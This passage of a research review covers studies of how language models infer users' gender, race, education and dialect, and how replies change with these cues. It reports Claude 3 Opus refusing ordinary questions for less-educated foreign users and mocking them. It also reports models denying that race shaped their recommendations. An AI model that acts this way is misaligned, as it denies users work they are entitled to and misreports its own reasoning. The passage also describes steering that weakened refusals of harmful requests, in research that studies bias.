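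GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the requests made "as a man/woman" and asked for other information instead, but it answered when the context mentioned a sport. It recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases with a male-associated sport and 62.5% with a female-associated one, a gap of about 20 percentage points. However, the paper's methods section describes the measure as the share of "stereotypical" recommendations. If that means female-stereotyped jobs for users with female-associated sports, their share of male-stereotyped recommendations would be 37.5% and the gap would be about 45 points.

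If post-training changed replies only when a user names an identity, it would produce this combination of refusals and stereotyped advice. But the experiment had no base version of GPT-5 for comparison, so it cannot show when either behaviour arose.

The test also does not show that GPT-5 inferred gender from the sport and used it to choose the job. Someone who boxes might seem suited to physical work whatever their gender, and the researchers could not read GPT-5's activations. A smaller test gave GPT-OSS only a first name and asked it to suggest a sport. It proposed dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names as for male-sounding ones, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding names. This result is less ambiguous because a first name is little help in predicting which sport someone would enjoy, except through what can be inferred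 from it about the person, but the test used only ten names.

### The dashboard study and the wording objection

Earlier work had already claimed that information about users can be read from a chat model's internal state. In 2024, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* presented probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The study had no large set of real conversations labelled with users' backgrounds, so it used 13,900 conversations role-played by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. To read an attribute, it added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or age, and so on) after the user's last message and applied a probe to the final token. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

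A second set of probes used the end of the user's message, with nothing added. They predicted the attributes slightly less accurately, at 91% to 96%, but were better for steering. For each attribute, the researchers steered the model in opposite directions on 30 questions chosen because the answer might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the intended kind of user for 93% to 100% of the questions with the second set of probes, compared with 80% to 93% with the first. The direction that best predicts an attribute therefore does not always affect the reply most.

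In one example, the model changed the information it gave, not just its tone. When asked about getting to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later called the probes' accuracy into question by measuring how well the same attributes could be predicted from the text alone. A simple classifier that saw only which short sequences of text occurred in each conversation scored 92% to 98%. All the published scores for the first set of probes fell within that classifier's margin of error, and all those for the second set were below its estimate. The likely reason is that the researchers' prompt for generating the conversations with GPT-3.5 included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender", so the wording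 revealed the attribute.

Garg calls what the text alone can predict the floor, and what a perfect reader of the full input could predict the ceiling. A probe's score then becomes a share of the distance between them:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When baseline accuracy is 95%, even a perfect probe can beat it by only five points, which is weak evidence that the model inferred anything. Garg concludes that the dashboard accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

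A probe has more room to outperform a text classifier when the wording differs between training and testing. Garg gives an example from probes that detect whether a statement is true. A text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations scored 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.94. For user attributes, the text classifier's score dropped to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's. A probe that stayed near 95% under the same change would be detecting something beyond wording.

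### Evidence that wording cannot explain

Messages that mention a name or job are worded very differently from messages that state the user's identity. A classifier that had learned only the wording of sentences such as "I'm a woman" would have almost no basis for inferring gender from "I work as a nanny". The probes did infer gender from such messages, so the model itself must associate the job with the gender.

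This leaves open whether the model assigns the gender to the user or only to the word "nanny". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti partly addressed this with validation messages that mention several people, such as one in which a pregnant user describes a man who gave up his seat. The probes still classified the user correctly. But the messages about names and jobs were all in the first person. A message such as "my sister is a nanny" would distinguish the two possibilities.

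Probes trained on artificial cues about the user can transfer poorly to real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the model's own belief about the user, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. The training data were short tasks that began with an invented cue about the user. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common answers equal weight, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on new cues of the same kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. Some of the drop may reflect a different mix of users, but it suggests that a model represents an announced identity differently from one it has picked up gradually. Most of the evidence in this area comes from announced identities or obvious cues.

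The wording objection does not apply to steering, because a count of words cannot change a reply. Holmov and colleagues built a steering method that uses two copies of a model. The first copy processes a conversation, and a learned map compresses its activation into 128 numbers. The second copy receives only a question about the user and those numbers, which a second map adds to its activations. Training adjusts both maps until the second copy answers as the model would after processing the conversation, so the numbers have to encode what the model has inferred about the user.

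In Llama 3.1 8B, steering through these numbers changed the model's answer about a chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for steering in a random direction. The steering was not very selective, since answers about untargeted attributes also changed 37% of the time.

Holmov and colleagues used the same method to change how often Llama 3.1 refused harmful requests. It refused 98% of them without intervention, and 62% of the same requests when the user's inferred intent was shifted towards benign. Shifting the user's inferred gender had no more effect than a random shift. The direction for intent may partly represent how harmful a request looks, because many of the conversations used to define it were attempts to get around safety training. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that a model's representation of the user affects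 its replies, at least when it concerns the user's motives.

Adding a direction shows that it can change a reply, and researchers can remove it to test whether ordinary replies depend on it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of five-turn conversations that differed only in cues such as foods, hobbies and cultural references. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations. This may be because White users are closer to what the models assume by default. Holmov and colleagues decoded the default user from three models in real conversations and found that it was male, European and middle-income, though with low confidence.

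The more a cue changed a model's activations, the more it tended to change the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Subtracting the race direction from Qwen3 8B's activations lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by up to 13 percentage points, while subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. A strength of 1 deletes the activation's component along the direction, but the 13-point drop came at a strength of 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large.

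As Yan and colleagues point out, their experiment does not separate the effect of inferred identity from the effect of the cue's topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model has inferred the user's race, or because the conversation was already about Black culture. Using dialect as the cue could avoid this problem, because the two tenants ask the same question about the same landlord. But none of these studies trained or tested a probe on dialect.

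### Beliefs that a model reveals but may not state

It is not obvious whether a probe's labels should describe the user or the model's belief about the user. If a model takes a male user for a woman, a probe that outputs "female" matches the model's belief but not the user's actual gender. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by defining a model's revealed beliefs as the assumptions behind its replies. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief that the user lives in Japan.

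Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce then trained decoders for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. A decoder is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to take in activations from the original and answer questions about them in plain English. Unlike a linear probe, which reads one attribute, a decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

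Choi and colleagues tested the decoders on real conversations from people who had stated their gender in a survey. For the smaller model, the decoder matched the person's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. For the larger model, the decoder matched the person's gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two ways of asking directly. They suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. Auditors who rely on asking a model about its user could therefore miss a belief that shapes its replies.

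Unlike a linear probe, the decoder starts with the same weights as the model it reads, so it might reconstruct what the user wrote and make the same guess itself instead of reading the model's guess. Two further results make it less likely that this fully explains the decoder's answers. Changing the activations until the decoder gave a different answer also changed the model's replies, although this worked reliably only for decoders that read every layer. The decoder also predicted the effects of targeted edits to the model's internal circuits, which were not used in its training.

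The revealed beliefs were less stable than the term implies. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. They found only two requests that gave usable results for gender in the smaller model, one for an imagined obituary and one for an imagined Wikipedia summary. They found none that worked for the other attributes or for the larger model. A model's assumptions about a user seem to depend partly on what the user asks next.

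### Readable, faithful and used

A probe may recover an attribute perfectly from a model even if that attribute has little effect on what the model writes. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) separates three properties that earlier work often treated as one. Information is readable if a probe can recover it, faithful if the model's arrangement of groups matches how the real groups differ, and used if the model's answers depend on it. The experiments mainly used the base model Mistral-7B and concerned identities named in the prompt, such as a Democrat aged 18 to 29, so they are about the person whose answers the model is predicting, not a speaker it has inferred.

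To measure faithfulness, Robbani calculated how far apart each pair of groups was in their answers to Pew Research Center surveys, then how far apart the model's activations were when the prompt described each group. The correlation between the two sets of distances shows how closely the differences between groups in the model match those in the surveys. After correcting for the search over more than a thousand places in the model, the correlation was 0.63 for combinations of age and party, and between 0.21 and 0.32 for race and religion.

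Some of this could come from the identity words themselves, which is a version of Garg's objection, so Robbani controlled for how similar the words were. At one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.59 for five of the six combinations. For the sixth, race and religion, it fell to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

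The model made little use of this map. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their average error. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the prediction moved by only 1.7 points. Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's. This affected the answers most clearly for race and political ideology, where the map was among the least faithful. For age and party, where the map was most faithful, no effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

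The most direct way to test whether the two tenants get different replies is to change the message and compare the replies, as the careers test did. A probe that told the tenants apart would not show that their replies differ. Large steering effects would not prove it either, because researchers often push activations further than an ordinary message would.

### Whether these representations predate post-training

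The studies that inferred information about a speaker from a conversation all used models already built for chat, and Yan and colleagues list base models as an open question. Base models are harder to study partly because they have no user. In a chat, "I" in the user's message means the user and "you" means the model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) attributes this convention to post-training, so its test had to be reworded for use on a base model.

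Their comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B is the closest available on the user's side. It covers the attention heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt through to the model's answer. These heads already exist in the base model. The ten strongest early heads in the chat version have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 in the base model. This overstates the growth because the heads were chosen for their strength after training. A line fitted across the early heads shows an increase of about a third. The heads that retrieve the model's own answer hardly changed.

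If a speaker's background affects a model's answers in the same way as a speaker's opinion, pretraining would create the effect and post-training would strengthen it. That would fit the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that fine-tuning can bring out a bias that a base model barely shows. But the comparison may not hold, because users state their opinions openly, while a model has to infer their background from dialect.

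There is more evidence about how models represent the character they play than about how they represent the user. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. In all three models they studied, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the ordinary Assistant. They then ran role-played replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version and found almost the same pattern. Some of that similarity could come from the text, since both versions processed the same replies.

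Steering gives stronger evidence here too. Lu and colleagues took the direction that separates the Assistant from other roles in the chat versions of two models and added it to the base versions as these completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often in religious terms. The Assistant therefore seems to build on characters that the base models already had. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced traits such as sycophancy back to early pretraining in OLMo 3 and found much the same in Apertus 8B, except that early directions for "evil" had almost no effect on the chat version of Apertus.

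In long simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues could largely predict from the user's latest message how close the model's next reply would be to the ordinary Assistant character. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation. Practical questions kept the model close to the Assistant, and messages from emotionally vulnerable users moved it away. The character the model adopts therefore depends on what the user writes, as p(c|s,x) allows, but these conversations did not test whether it also depends on the user's background.

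The evidence on named identities is mixed. Robbani found a similar map of groups in a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so the map can form without post-training. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models had to judge texts as members of a given group would. Giving the model a demographic profile brought its judgements closer to the group's in 10 of 11 base models, but in only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned ones. Post-training seems to weaken the effect of an assigned identity in that task. In Robbani's survey task, changing the identity had little effect in either version of Mistral, at under 2% of the error in the base model and 3.9% in the tuned one.

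To test this directly for the speaker, researchers could train a probe on a base model and apply it to the chat version. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes this design as a way to look for information that a tuned model has but refuses to give. For dialect, researchers could train the probe on a base model's activations for AAE and SAE texts with the same meaning, then apply it to a chat model's activations for the tenants' messages. The probe would also have to outperform a classifier given only the words, which would be difficult because the wording itself carries the dialect. It would help to test the probe on dialect features that were absent from the training texts. If it still worked, the chat model would have kept a distinction that the base model already made. Researchers would then need to steer both versions along the probe's direction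 to find out whether post-training had changed its effect on the reply.

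## How answers change with the user's apparent background

Other studies compare a model's replies, rather than its activations, when different users ask the same question. They signal the user's background with short biographies, first names, past conversations, dialect or explicit statements of identity. Different cues for the same group often give different results.

### Biographies before exam questions

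In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that language models gave less accurate answers when a prompt described the user as uneducated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that Perez and colleagues compared only "very educated" with "very uneducated" users, used a single set of questions, and reported no baseline. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a broader version of the test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

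Each prompt began with a short biography of the user, followed by a multiple-choice question whose right answer is the same for everyone. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English or country of origin. The questions came from two sets: 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less-educated users and for non-native speakers of English than with no biography. On SciQ, the drop was clear only for Claude. Llama 3 did slightly worse for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers, and GPT-4 showed no significant change. A foreign background mattered much less when the user was highly educated. Claude was less accurate for educated Iranians than with no biography but more accurate for educated Chinese users, and the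 other two models hardly varied by country.

Claude also refused some users much more often, which the other models did not do.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals to less-educated foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less-educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It refused to answer questions from less-educated users from Iran or Russia on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026)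 notes more generally that refusals by safety-tuned models can depend on who the user seems to be.

Real users might see smaller gaps. Language models wrote the biographies of the less-educated users, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that such biographies tend towards caricature. Few people give a chatbot their biography before asking a question, although one with a memory feature may store similar information about them.

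### Replies in mock dialect

Some of Claude's replies imitated the speech of the person in the biography. One contained a stage direction about speaking in "simple, broken English". Another began "I tink da monkey gonna learn", and a third included "Well shucks" and a remark about the user's "mighty big scientific words".

These replies may be evidence that the biography changed which character answers (c in the earlier formula), and not just the amount of detail. Stage directions are common in scripts and role-play, but the ordinary Assistant has little reason to write them. The examples don't all suggest the same character, though. The "Well shucks" reply is addressed to the user, as a folksy character's might be. In the sentence about the monkey, the model could be writing as the user and continuing the biography instead of answering. Alternatively, the Assistant may still have been answering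 and clumsily tried to match the user's style.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not count mock dialect separately from other condescension, and they did not examine the model's activations. Researchers could test the idea by measuring how far such replies are from the ordinary Assistant, using the direction that Lu and colleagues found.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps in general, one of which is the training data. Studies have found that native English speakers judge non-native speakers to be less intelligent, competent and trustworthy, and a model could learn the same bias from what people write. This explanation is close to the hypothesis about web text.

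The other explanation is that human raters created the gaps during RLHF. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on their judgements could reward less accurate answers to less-educated users. But poorly informed ratings would lower accuracy for everyone unless those raters mostly judged replies to prompts that sounded uneducated, because otherwise the model could not learn which users to give the misconceptions to. Poole-Dayan and colleagues add that RLHF may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead, which would explain refusals better than it explains wrong answers. They tested only finished chat models, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

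### Names in real ChatGPT requests

A much larger study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), found far less difference. The researchers, who work at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, took real requests to ChatGPT and used six of the company's models to generate new replies as if the user had a different first name. A language model compared the replies, and people checked a sample of its judgements on public conversations.

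Neither gender nor race made a significant difference to the quality of the replies. Fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs for random English requests showed a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The results for race are less certain because the evaluating model's judgements matched people's less closely on race.

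Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found the bias was about 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. In one example, a user typed only "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told "Anthony" that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

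Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced the differences for first names, which counts against the idea that it created them. The comparison does not show how much of the bias before reinforcement learning came from the base model and how much came from supervised fine-tuning. A first name is also a weak cue, so the result may not hold for dialect.

### Past conversations as the cue

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations instead of invented biographies. They took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a public collection in which 1,396 people talked to 21 chatbots and reported their backgrounds. After each conversation, they added a question about a medical symptom, a legal right, a government benefit, a politically charged fact or a starting salary. A doctor checked the medical questions to make sure the answers should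 not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered the salary questions with a number and all the others with yes or no.

Both models' answers changed with the user's background in all five areas. In some areas, the probability of "yes" differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. No group was at a disadvantage in every area. Non-White users got lower salary suggestions than White users, but most non-White groups were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Women were less likely than men to be told that they qualified for benefits, but Llama 3 suggested higher salaries for them. Older users got lower salary suggestions and less encouragement to see a doctor.

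"Sensitive" here means that a difference was detectable, and with thousands of conversations, even very small differences are detectable. The largest average salary gap between ethnic groups or genders was just over $400. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated the test with three other models and a second set of conversations, recording the models' answers instead of the probabilities. Between the groups that differed most, at most about 2.5 answers in 50 changed, and salary suggestions differed by at most $571. Answers varied much more between individual conversations, with salary suggestions up to $20,000 apart. Younger users got slightly lower salary suggestions, the reverse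 of what Kearney and colleagues found.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of a conversation predicted the answers best, whereas the title of the earlier paper attributes the differences to the way people talk. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary suggestions, and those about job hunting led to lower ones. They compared the salaries Gemma 3 12B suggested to pairs of users, and the average gap was as follows:

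| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the group added $14 at most, while changing the topic added at least $173. Most of the variation remained when the group and topic stayed the same.

The topics a group raises more often can put it at a disadvantage. Younger users talked more about job hunting, which partly explains why they received lower salary suggestions. But controlling for topic reduced the influence of users' backgrounds by only about 14%.

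The models were also poor at inferring a writer's background from a conversation. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on two smaller models did only slightly better than chance. The strong results from probes on announced identities and obvious cues may therefore not carry over to ordinary conversations.

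### Stating an identity or writing in dialect

None of these studies isolates dialect, but Haq and Saldías compared it directly with stated identity. They prompted Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, they described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, they gave no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE.

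Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the task 1,743 times, and the failures depended heavily on whether the prompt stated an identity. When the user said he was Black, Gemma gave 630 evasive replies, about 29% of its replies for that profile. It gave 116 (5%) when the prompt was written in AAE and 95 (4%) when it was written in SAE with no stated identity. GPT-5's career advice also differed depending on whether the user stated an identity or only implied it.

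Haq and Saldías found that a stated identity made Gemma less likely to do the task, most of all when that identity was Black. They also conclude that stated identities set off safety filters and that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around them, but the evidence for these conclusions is weak. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals on policy grounds, and the White profile received more of those than any other. The rest were replies such as a request to "provide the full prompt", which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence. AAE users also fared about the same as SAE users who said nothing about themselves, so the dialect did not bypass any restriction that SAE users faced.

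The wording of the replies changed too. When asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models mentioned "legal trouble" to users who said they were Black or Singaporean, but gave his conviction and prison term when the instruction was in dialect. Gemma ended one reply to the Black sales executive by wishing him luck with his work. Across all the prompts, replies to instructions in dialect were slightly more negative about their subjects and slightly closer to the Wikipedia text, though similarity differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

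The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". Haq and Saldías drafted it with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but no native speaker wrote it. It is much more casual than the SAE version, so the blunter replies may be a response to informality. An equally casual SAE instruction would have separated the effect of dialect from that of informality.

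*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that the tone of career advice from GPT-4 and a Llama model varied with the user's stated identity. Neither model ever refused to give the advice, and replies were similar in length across identities.

### Different cues for the same group

Two studies from January 2026 tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) signalled age, gender and race to seven models through names, stated identities and past conversations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested cues for race and gender, including African American English, with 14.8 million prompts that asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, legal and salary advice.

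Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the answers under different cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report an average of about 0.66 for the same group under different types of cue. The difference probably comes from what they correlated. Weeber and colleagues compared whole answers, b + d, where b is a model's answer to a question with no cue and d is the change that a cue makes. The value of b depends on the question. For example, a model suggests a higher salary for a software engineer than for a cleaner under any cue. If b has nine times the variance of d, the answers under two cues will correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 even if the cues' effects are uncorrelated.

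Tonneau and colleagues subtracted b first and correlated only the changes. Names drawn from different lists had almost identical effects (0.99), and these effects were fairly similar to those of stated identities (0.84). The effects of past conversations were less similar to those of the other cues (about 0.70), and the effects of AAE were the least similar (about 0.49). The type of cue mattered more than the identity it signalled, since changes were more similar between Black and White users signalled by the same type of cue (0.98) than between Black users signalled by different types.

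Weeber and colleagues also found that conclusions about bias depended on the cue. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, they found significant differences between groups in 20 when the user stated an identity, in 9 with past conversations and in only 1 when a name appeared in the system prompt. Users who stated an older age, for example, got salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher and more advice to see a doctor, but Kearney and colleagues had found lower salary suggestions and less such advice for older users whose age the models could only infer from a conversation. The two studies used different models, however.

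These results count against the idea that a model has a single persona for each group. Suppose a model had one way of replying to Black users, and cues affected its answers only by raising the probability it assigned to the user being Black. Let D be the difference between its answers to a given question at probability 1 and at probability 0. A cue that raised the probability from p₀ to p would change the answer by (p − p₀) × D. Weak cues would have smaller effects than strong ones, but in the same direction and in the same proportions across questions. Apart from noise, the effects of any two cues for the group would therefore correlate at 1.

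Tonneau and colleagues found that in 8 of 9 combinations of task and model, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, by margins too large to be noise. Gender cues also conflicted in 8 of 9 combinations. In 32.4% of cases, a researcher who used only one cue for race would have found a different direction of bias from the one most cues showed.

They also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

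| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name | 5–11% | about 0% | 9–36% |
| Past conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo never guessed that a user was Black from African American English (AAE), yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that wording can change an answer without the model inferring race. They point to readability, which differs between the cues and predicted the answers in every combination of task and model. But Choi and colleagues found that asking a model about its user is an unreliable way to learn what it has inferred. A probe for dialect would better test whether OLMo had inferred anything.

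These results are compatible with a narrower version of the hypothesis about web text. A model may link AAE with one kind of speaker and the words "Black male" in a profile with another, because the two appear in different kinds of text. It would then have many overlapping sets of associations with Black users, each tied to particular cues. If so, a test with names or stated identities would be weak evidence of how a model treats the first tenant, who wrote in AAE.

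### Adaptation and stereotyping

Differences between answers can be appropriate, because the same answer can serve some people badly. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared the safety ratings given to health and financial advice with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, that knowledge lowered the ratings from 5 to 3 out of 7.

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between useful adaptation and stereotyping with two students who ask which universities to consider. The first mentions being Black, and may well want to hear about historically Black colleges. Including them is useful adaptation, because the student offered the information and it bears on the request. The second mentions only volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. If the model makes similar suggestions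 to this student, it is stereotyping, because it is inferring the student's race from an activity open to anyone, and then a preference from the race.

Kantharuban and colleagues sent models 120,000 requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations. Stated identity had the largest effect on the answers, and references to associated activities or places had a smaller but consistent one. African American English and other dialects had a minimal effect on which places the models recommended, but they did affect the reasons the models gave. When dialect was the only cue, the models put more emphasis on part-time work for Black students and on lenient admissions for Hispanic students.

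A user would have trouble noticing this. When asked afterwards, models often denied that race had played any part. In cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied using race, the neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who revealed nothing about themselves. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports a related pattern for coding requests with cues about the user. Models mentioned nationality in 30.2% of their reasoning sections but only 8.6% of their replies.

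Leaving identity out of a request does not make the reply neutral. White users in the study by Kantharuban and colleagues got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, so the default already resembled what White users received when they did. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, asked 18 models to guess who had written questions that contained no demographic clues. GPT-5 almost always declined, but models that did guess mostly described the writers as White, urban and highly educated.

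Stereotypes can even outweigh what users say about themselves. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three models on synthetic conversations in which users stated their gender and then discussed hobbies, foods or drinks associated with another gender. All three models came to represent some of these users as the other gender.

Even adaptation that works on average can fail individuals. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of 1,000 real respondents. Adding each respondent's demographic profile raised the correlation between the model's answers and the respondents' actual answers by 0.03 to 0.27 for five of the models. But the models also moved towards the typical answers of each group. In 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's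 centre than the respondent's own answers were. The equivalent figure for pairs of real people from the same group was about 50%.

This comparison makes the models look worse than it should. When a model has only a person's profile, the group's typical answer is usually the best prediction, so even an ideal predictor would score well above 50%. The results for Qwen2.5 7B are better evidence of harm. When the model was given a profile, for 69.4% of respondents its answers were closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers were, yet their correlation with the real answers fell from 0.599 to 0.550.

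Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments, and all seven models' answers moved away from the group's centre. The researchers suggest that a conversation supplies details about the individual that a profile lacks. However, a language model wrote the simulated user's messages from the same profile, so the conversations contained no further evidence of the real person's values. The correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the real answers fell from 0.613 with a profile to between 0.539 and 0.574 with a conversation, which is below the 0.584 it had with no information about the user.

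## Stereotypes evoked by dialect, and whether human feedback removes them

Most of the experiments so far mixed dialect with other factors, such as conversation topic or how casual the writing was. Sociolinguists have a method for separating how people speak from what they say. Researchers have adapted it to language models, and several studies have used it to test whether training on human feedback removes covert stereotypes.

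### Matched guises, from voices to probabilities

In a matched guise experiment, listeners hear the same message in two languages, dialects or accents, known as guises, and judge the speakers' characters. Because the message stays the same, any difference in the judgements reflects the listeners' attitudes to a way of speaking or to the people they associate with it. Such experiments, which date back to 1960, have shown that people recognise AAE speakers as Black more often than chance and attach racial stereotypes to them. In one experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE instead of SAE.

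Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, turned this technique into matched guise probing. They place a text in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and record the probability the model gives to each of a list of adjectives as the next word. They then do the same with a text that has the same meaning in the other dialect. Neither prompt mentions race. For n pairs of texts, the association score of an adjective x is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

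q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ P(x | AAE textᵢ) / P(x | SAE textᵢ) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. The table shows how to calculate the score for "lazy" from three pairs of texts, using invented probabilities.

| Pair | "Lazy" after the AAE text | "Lazy" after the SAE text | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
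| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The average is 0.29, which means that "lazy" is typically about 34% more probable after the AAE text. The word's probability still never exceeds 0.4% here. The score measures how much the dialect changes that probability, not how often the model would call anyone lazy.

Small changes to a prompt can also change these probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann and colleagues averaged over several prompts. They also ran a second version of the test with unpaired tweets, which differ in content as well as dialect. This version is less strict but closer to real use, since people who speak differently also tend to talk about different things. The two versions gave similar results, but most of the paper's figures combine them, so some of the reported effect may come from topic.

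The method measures the traits a model associates with a writer (the speaker s in the earlier formula), as if the model were describing the writer to someone else. It does not measure how the model would answer the writer, so it does not show which character c would reply.

### What twelve models associated with AAE

Hofmann and colleagues probed 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their paired texts were 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students chose the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. Other researchers repeated the studies in 2012.

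For comparison, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues also used prompts without dialect that named the group as "Black" or "White". Their 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the five strongest associations in each case.

| Model | When the prompt names Black people | When the text is in AAE |
|---|---|---|
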